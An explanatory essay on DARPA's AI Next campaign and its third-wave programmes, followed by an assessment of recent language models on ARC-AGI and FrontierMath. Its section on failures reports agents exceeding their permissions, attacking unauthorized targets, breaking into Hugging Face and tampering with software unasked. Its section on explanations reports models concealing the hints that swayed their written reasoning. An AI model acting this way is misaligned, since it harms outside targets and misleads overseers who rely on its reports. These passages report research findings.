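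Highnam's slides suggest that common sense was to be the main third-wave project. He grouped DARPA's AI investments under the foundations of machine learning, the application of AI to military problems, and common-sense reasoning, which closely match the three aims he later gave the senators. Under common sense, he listed other people's motives, simple physics and general knowledge of the world, but not explanation. He also left explanation out of the subjects for new programs, even though he labelled the third wave "explain" in the same slides. XAI already had funding and teams, so it didn't need a new call, but the omission makes explanation look more like an existing commitment than a priority for growth.

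The third wave remained vague. In 2020 Highnam said DARPA still had to "explore and define" what the next wave of AI technologies would be. That year Bill Scherlis, by then director of the Information Innovation Office, asked in his slides what would come after symbolic AI and machine learning.

### From tools to partners

Valerie Browning, the director of DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, described the goal as "machines transitioning from tools to collaborative partners", according to Defense One's *Inside the Pentagon's Plan to Make Computers ‘Collaborative Partners’*. She said that today's machines do only what people tell them, whereas a partner would suggest courses of action and join a discussion. Walker used similar language when he announced AI Next. The idea was older than the campaign. Gunning had written about "artificially intelligent partners" in 2016, and DARPA also described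 computers as partners in its 2017 budget request.

This gives XAI a clearer place in the campaign than the waves do. People expect a colleague to be able to answer "Why did you do that?" and would find it hard to work with one who couldn't. But they expect more than explanations. Highnam told the senators that a machine would also need to know when to speak and what each person already knew, and that people would soon switch it off for "interrupting to state the obvious".

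In 2016, DARPA left the question of what the listener already knew out of XAI. An analyst who has worked with a system for a year doesn't want to be told again that a truck has wheels. Highnam expected machines to need common sense before they could judge what a listener already knows. On his account, even a very successful XAI program would have produced a better tool rather than a partner.

John Everett, deputy director of the Information Innovation Office, gave a more practical reason for explanation. He told Defense One that engineers sometimes build systems they don't fully understand, which makes problems extremely difficult to correct. Gunning had promised the least on this point. Everett was thinking of the people who build and repair systems, who are probably better placed than an analyst to act on an explanation.

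### Fast, small bets

DARPA also wanted to test new ideas faster. In July 2018 it announced Artificial Intelligence Exploration, which became a major part of AI Next. The agency would publish a topic, choose proposals and start work within about three months. Each project could receive up to $1 million and had 18 months to show whether its idea was feasible. According to Breaking Defense, DARPA also hoped to reach university researchers before companies hired them.

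XAI had taken nine months to go from its call for proposals to the start of work. At the rates Gunning estimated in 2016, one XAI team would cost $1.2 million to $3 million over 18 months. For the price of an XAI team at the top of that range, DARPA could try several exploratory projects and stop after 18 months if they failed. Browning said the most promising might become full programs.

Futurism's *DARPA Is Funding Research Into AI That Can Explain What It's "Thinking"* presented the initiative as funding for systems that can explain how they reached an answer. But the first topic, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction*, which DARPA announced on August 24, 2018, called for AI that could generate, test and refine scientific hypotheses. Such a system would produce explanations of the world, but it might be unable to explain why it had picked one hypothesis over another. Futurism had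 conflated explanatory and explainable models, as DARPA tended to do in its own talks.

DARPA renewed the initiative in August 2019 with its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2019). In December 2021 it opened a full program, *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction and Modeling (ASKEM)* (2021), with nearly the same name as the first topic. The program was meant to build tools for creating and maintaining complex models and simulators. It probably grew out of the exploratory project. If so, the initiative worked as Browning had hoped at least once.

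A team can find out in 18 months whether a network can produce a new kind of explanation, but it would struggle in that time to build a system, recruit analysts, and learn whether the explanations improve the analysts' decisions over months of work. XAI's four-year plan was slower but left more time for experiments with people.

### Four sister programs

DARPA had other programs for other weaknesses of machine learning. The bread truck that a network flags because of wet tarmac helps to show how they differed. The last column gives an illustration of how each program's methods might help, although none of the programs worked on this case:

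| Program | Weakness | Possible help with the truck |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | Users can't tell why a system gave its answer | Tells the analyst that the tarmac raised the score |
| Lifelong Learning Machines | Systems stop learning after training, or forget old skills when they learn new ones | Lets the network learn from her correction |
| Machine Common Sense | Systems lack everyday knowledge | Gives it the knowledge that rain wets everything in the yard |
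| Assured Autonomy | Engineers can't guarantee that learning systems will behave safely | Warns that today's pictures differ from the training pictures |
| GARD | Opponents can fool systems | Makes it harder to disguise a truck that really is suspicious |

**Lifelong Learning Machines**, which DARPA announced in 2017, aimed to build systems that keep learning while in use. Training a network on a new task changes the same weights it uses for old ones, so a network that learns to recognise boats may lose its ability to recognise trucks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Highnam hoped the program would keep systems from "drifting out of sync with the world". Gunning had wanted explanations to help analysts notice this kind of drift, while the new program aimed to let the system adapt by itself. The two approaches could work well together, since someone should check what a system has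 learned after it changes. But continual change also makes explanation harder, because what an analyst learned about the network last month may no longer be true.

**Machine Common Sense** started in October 2018, a month after the AI Next announcement, and took two approaches. In one, researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and other agents much as infants do, then compare them with milestones from developmental psychology. In the other, they would build a store of common-sense knowledge, partly by having software extract it from the web, and test it with questions about everyday matters. Defense One gives the example of software that can identify a dog's breed but can't determine whether the dog needs food and water. This program most closely matched Launchbury's diagnosis that machine learning lacks context. It was also a more direct response to the caption about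 a baby holding a baseball bat, because common sense might prevent the mistake, whereas an explanation might only reveal why the software chose "bat".

**Assured Autonomy** funded the main alternative to DARPA's argument for explanations. Its researchers worked on mathematical proofs of safety, tests in simulation, and monitors that detect when a system's surroundings no longer resemble its training data. If a drone trained over land is sent out to sea, such a monitor could warn its operator without explaining any of the drone's decisions. The researchers also developed assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They wanted software to keep reassessing these arguments while the system was running.

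For fiscal 2018 to 2020, DARPA budgeted almost as much for Assured Autonomy ($58.8 million) as for XAI ($62.3 million), including its requests for 2020. Gunning had called explanations "essential", but DARPA was evidently not relying on them alone. This was sensible because there was little evidence for either approach, although funding them separately did not show which helped users more.

In its 2018 budget document, DARPA called Assured Autonomy "an outgrowth" of XAI, probably because some of its work was first planned under XAI. In the May 2017 budget request, XAI's plans for the following year included methods for predictable autonomous operation, common-sense reasoning about the physical world, and the design of human-machine teams. By February 2018, Assured Autonomy had its own funding, and DARPA had moved the plans for common sense and teams to a program called Human-Machine Symbiosis.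 Over the same period, XAI's budget figure for fiscal 2018 fell from $23.8 million to $18.4 million.

DARPA therefore had some third-wave research in XAI's budget more than a year before AI Next. This is modest evidence that its managers saw a practical connection between explanation and common sense, though agencies sometimes group unrelated work under one heading for convenience. According to the same request, XAI was once called Understanding Machine Intelligence. Gunning was already using the new name in August 2016, so the old one probably dates from the program's planning.

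**GARD**, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, dealt with attacks such as the altered picture of a panda. In describing AI Next, DARPA warned that changes that "would never fool a human" easily deceive machine-learning systems. An explanation might help someone spot an attack, for instance by showing that a network identified a tank based on an empty patch of sky. But it wouldn't protect a system that has to act before anyone reads the explanation.

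In its 2018 budget document, DARPA planned another program on deception, for systems that use radio signals, and asked that their devices explain their suggested actions "to the maximum extent possible". DARPA was beginning to want explanations in other programs as well as in the one devoted to explainable AI.

### The end of the campaign

DARPA now lists AI Next as complete but gives no end date. It was still directing researchers to a 2022 announcement for exploration projects, so the campaign outlasted XAI, which ended in 2021. In its closing summaries, DARPA doesn't report how much of the $2 billion it spent or whether security clearance vetting can now be done in a week.

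In 2023 DARPA started another initiative, AI Forward, to look for new research directions that would lead to trustworthy AI for national security. It began with workshops where researchers discussed what to work on next.

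## Has AI since 2018 borne out the three-wave account?

While AI Next was running, the machine learning it set out to go beyond changed a great deal. The best-known systems are now language models, neural networks that engineers train to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text and then train further, often by reinforcement learning. *Intelligent Partnership in War*, a defence analyst's 2025 article for Forecast International, places them in the second wave because they learn statistical associations from data. They are therefore a fair test of the limits DARPA's leaders ascribed to that wave, whose systems were supposed to need too many examples, adapt badly, hardly reason, fail unpredictably and be unable to explain themselves.

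### Learning from a few examples

Launchbury complained that a network needed 50,000 or 100,000 examples to learn what a child learns from one or two. ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019, requires learning from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a handful of before-and-after pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AI systems scored below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5%.

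However, the models had probably been trained on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the same foundation, describes giving Google's Gemini 3 the grids as numbers, without mentioning the test or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours the puzzles use. The foundation concluded that Gemini's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. Developers can also use a model to generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them.

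A model can now pick up a new rule from three examples, but only after training on a vast number of other things. Bayesian Program Learning was likewise trained on 30 alphabets before it learned a new letter from one example. The large dataset is now needed for this earlier training rather than for each new task. An analyst who wants a system to recognise a new model of truck may need only a few photographs. But if she has a new kind of sensor whose output resembles nothing in the training data, she may well need a large dataset again.

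### Adapting to an unfamiliar game

The foundation built a later test, ARC-AGI-3, to be harder to practise for. Each task is a small video game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

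The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard. Many people failed at particular games, and the designers reworked the games that too few people could finish.

A model gets credit for finishing a level and for doing so in few moves:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

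Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the model took. If people typically need 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores 25%. The foundation caps the score slightly above 100%, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so a model is not penalized for thinking longer, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out.

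When the foundation released the full test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both models played the 55 games that the foundation reserves for testing commercial models, using a minimal interface that is the same for every company.

Astra scored much higher with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the game), called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

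| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the older model had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did the same. The fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The table also shows how much memory matters. With reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

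The foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even once it could finish the games. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It also kept notes on how each game worked in its own shorthand. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Other notes set out the game's rules and an ordered plan.

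Astra hadn't seen the games before and nobody had written models of them for it, but it built a model of each game and reasoned with it. This closely matches Launchbury's description of the third wave.

However, the games are simple worlds in which the same move always has the same effect and each level has a definite goal. A drone over a battlefield has to cope with bad pictures, weather, and opponents who are trying to deceive it. Astra was also expensive. Its best run in the standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they finished it. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games after a preview made the format public in July 2025. Even with these reservations, it is no longer true that statistical learning can't adapt to a new situation.

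### Reasoning about mathematics

Launchbury said second-wave systems had "minimal capability to reason". Mathematics is a demanding test of reasoning. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of original problems with answers that are hard to guess and that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems.

When Epoch released Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models. The two scores come from different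 sets of problems, but the corrections could hardly account for so large a rise.

The FrontierMath results show more than minimal reasoning. But in mathematics, unlike most military work, a computer can check an answer exactly, so developers can let a model try a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed. The foundation's paper on *ARC-AGI-3* argues that models reason well where they have enough knowledge of a field and the field supplies such a check. There is no such check for whether a truck at a depot is suspicious. FrontierMath is therefore strong evidence about problems with checkable answers, but rather weak evidence about that kind of judgement.

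### Failing without warning

Launchbury's phrase "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable" has held up better. In the foundation's early trials of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers at Duke University had designed with knowledge of a few of the games. It scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0.0% on another game, so the first result was a poor guide to the second.

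A model's failures can surprise its developers too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled the company, because the same model had solved an old open problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. OpenAI could find the cause only because it had a reason to doubt the score, whereas a user in the field would just see that the system had failed at something easy.

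The most serious recent failures involve agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the model Sol attacked unauthorized targets in 48% of cases. OpenAI reports that Astra did so in none.

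The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking of the two models. It tested a pre-release version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, in a fully simulated network. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), in 29.2% of runs Astra tampered with software that outside targets would go on to install, although nobody had asked it to, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Someone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised therefore can't rely on either test's figure alone.

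These errors also matter more than a wrong caption, because an agent acts on them, and it may take hundreds of actions in a row. If it goes seriously wrong once in every 1,000 actions on average, the chance that it completes 1,000 actions safely is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A model can get much better at each step and still be unreliable over a whole mission if people respond by giving it longer missions.

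### Plausible reasons and true ones

Launchbury imagined asking a classifier why it had labelled an image a cat, and hoped the answer would mention ears, paws and fur. Any current language model that accepts images can give that answer and discuss follow-up questions. Fluent reasons alone, however, do not solve the problem that DARPA set researchers in 2016.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether such reasons are true. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model had mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

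Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, and in them the models worked through the question as though the hint weren't there.

The models mentioned the hints less often on the harder of the two sets of questions that Chen and colleagues used. This is evidence against the idea that a model's written steps are closer to its real ones on hard problems. The idea is still plausible for long calculations, because a model has to write out its steps to solve them, whereas it can use a hint without writing about it. Newer models may do better, and the figures describe hints planted by researchers, so they aren't the error rate of every explanation. But they do show that a user can't assume an explanation is complete because it is sensible.

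Researchers have also looked inside the networks, much as one of the teams in DARPA's program did when it matched nodes to wheels and handlebars. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that its last digit is 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as children learn at school.

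The model's explanation gets the arithmetic right but describes its own computation poorly. It probably learned the explanation from texts in which people explain sums, and learned to add separately, because its training rewarded it for predicting the next word correctly. A user probably could not have detected the difference by questioning the model further.

Lindsey and colleagues could check their explanation of a model's answer by suppressing parts of the network and seeing whether the answer changed as expected. That makes it much better evidence than the model's own explanation. But their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each one took expert work to interpret. The method suits an engineer investigating a fault better than an analyst with a thousand alerts to review.

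In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, people can read the notes that Astra carries from one move to the next. In the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 99.9%, part of what it carries is reasoning that even the foundation couldn't see. Gunning's tension between performance and explainability reappears here, though the company's decision to hide the reasoning causes at least some of it.

### Did more of the same do it?

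On one reading of these results, statistical learning overcame its limits on adaptation and reasoning by scaling up, without a new kind of AI. OpenAI similarly describes Astra as the product of years of research and heavy investment in pretraining (in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what its developers intend). Gunning had already counted reinforcement learning as machine learning in his 2016 call, so all of these methods belong to the second wave.

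From 2019 to 2024, developers improved language models mostly by adding data and computing power to pretraining, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1, a test from 2019. Scores rose when models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to work through a problem in writing before answering. As of March 2026, models that didn't do this still performed poorly on the test.

Someone who favours this reading can answer that training produces the written reasoning too. The network is of the same general kind as before, and engineers still fit its weights to data and rewards. The difference is that it can now write out intermediate steps and use them to reach an answer.

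OpenAI hasn't published enough detail about how Astra works to settle the matter. The foundation gives models no tools in its official tests but acknowledges that a company could run its own tools on its servers. If Astra has a built-in search program or calculator, its score isn't a result for a neural network alone.

### Learning joined to code and logic

A second group of researchers thinks the successes came from combining learning with exact methods, as Launchbury recommended when he said the first two waves needed to be brought together. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) argues that computing something exactly with a program will always be more reliable than approximating it with a network.

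Its evidence includes puzzles about family relationships. A model might be given a story in which Anna is Ben's mother and Carl is Anna's brother, and have to identify how Carl is related to Ben. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered directly, it became less accurate as the chains of relatives grew longer. Accuracy stayed high when the model only turned the story into facts and an ordinary program applied rules such as "a mother's brother is an uncle". This is the division of labour that DARPA's table of strengths would suggest, with the network handling perception and the rules handling reasoning.

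AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, is a more ambitious example. It proposes proof steps in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step and reject invalid ones. A finished proof is therefore correct however the network found it, provided that someone has stated the problem correctly. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), which grew out of a French research workshop, cites the work.

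Astra also used code when ARC Prize let it write and run programs in a separate trial. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

But Astra still scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where it had no such tools, so programs can't be the whole explanation. Its shorthand supports this group's argument better, since the notes are symbolic and resemble the handcrafted knowledge of the first wave, although no expert crafted them. This fits Launchbury's expectation that a system would learn over time how its models should be structured. But DARPA generally expected engineers to design how learning and logic would be combined, and here the network seems to have learned to combine them without their help.

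DARPA doesn't accept that a model with tools is what it wanted. In February 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, a program meant to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, the modern form of the first wave. A bidder asked how to tell real integration from reasoning "tacked onto" a model. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), DARPA replies that the tacked-on kind often looks like a model sending requests to an outside reasoning system. That describes the family puzzles and Astra's maze programs fairly well. CLARA requires logic "in the guts" of the learning, both when the model trains and when it answers. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports DARPA's complaint that the industry's usual arrangement has weak assurance and no real safeguards.

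### Waiting for the third wave

Researchers in neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules, are the most inclined to say that the third wave hasn't arrived. DARPA's main program in this field is Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). When DARPA announced ANSR in June 2022, it made much the same complaints as Launchbury. It described machine learning as opaque, fragile and needing too much data, and symbolic systems as dependable but unable to handle real-world uncertainty (DARPA, 2022).

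DARPA's *ANSR* attributes several limits of machine learning to its failure to use context and background knowledge, a hypothesis that restates Launchbury's earlier argument in a form researchers can test. A network treats each set of data as separate, although one underlying cause often produces many observations. A system that knew rain wets a whole depot, for example, would disregard the wet tarmac.

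Under the program's definition, a trustworthy system must withstand disturbances and attacks, come with evidence about its safety, and be predictable relative to a specification. Unlike Gunning's, this definition doesn't require user understanding, which CLARA reintroduces. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, defines assurance as verifiability with strong explainability, ideally for people who know the subject but aren't experts in logic or machine learning. These are almost exactly the end users described in the 2016 call.

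Forecast International argues that ANSR and programs like it would be unnecessary if AI's future as an intelligent partner were secure. This argument is weak, because a program's existence shows only what DARPA worries about. The funding was also modest, totaling $46.6 million for fiscal 2023 to 2026 by Forecast International's figures, which include a budget request for the last year.

ANSR's results are more informative. *NEUSIS* (2024) describes a drone system from Monash University that searches for targets such as a red car. Neural networks identify objects, a symbolic map tracks where the target may be, and a planner chooses where to fly. On DARPA's simulated missions, the system found targets more often and located them more precisely than a strong baseline that also used separate parts for perception and planning. This is progress on a military task, but only in simulation, and beating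 another modular system doesn't show that it would beat a large learned model.

*NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) uses this approach to choose places for a drone to land. The system's rules produce a readable trace of each decision, and an expert can change a rule without retraining the network. It did better than small learned systems in 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials on real onboard hardware. The approach's main difficulty is that when the network mislabels part of the ground, the system applies its rules correctly to false information. The vehicles in the 2004 desert race had a similar problem with rocks and shadows.

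CLARA faces the same difficulty. Grosof's example is a rule against striking a target too close to a school bus. A logician can prove that the system will always obey the rule once it knows about the bus. But if the network misses one bus in 50, the proof gives no protection in those cases. A bidder pointed out that such guarantees depend on well-calibrated probabilities from the learned part. DARPA answered that systems should also report how uncertain their probabilities are, for example as a range. That helps if the range is right, but the range also comes from the network.

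Supporters can fairly say that a rule about school buses is better than none, and that it helps engineers decide where to concentrate their testing. Zheng (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, proposes using logic this way to separate the parts of a system that engineers can verify from those they can only test and monitor. This goal is more modest than a third wave of AI and more likely to be achieved soon.

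Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, a description by one of ANSR's teams, notes that people often call neuro-symbolic AI the "third wave" but acknowledges that nobody has yet substantiated the claims for it "in convincing, scaled examples". GPT-6 Astra is a large-scale example of adaptation and reasoning, and it came from the approach that DARPA expected to reach its limits. The case for neuro-symbolic AI now rests mainly on reliability and explanation. Learned systems are still weak in both, and the hybrids have so far succeeded there on small problems.

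The Pentagon is still funding attempts to combine learning and rules. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million project to give the combination a mathematical basis. CLARA will be a harder test of the idea. Over two years, each team must produce answers that a computer can fully verify, with no more errors than the best existing system makes. In the second phase, the team's system must also need less training data. The teams propose which systems theirs will be compared with, and an independent evaluator helps settle the choice. If those are small, specialised networks, a team could meet every target without showing that its method can do what the largest language models do.
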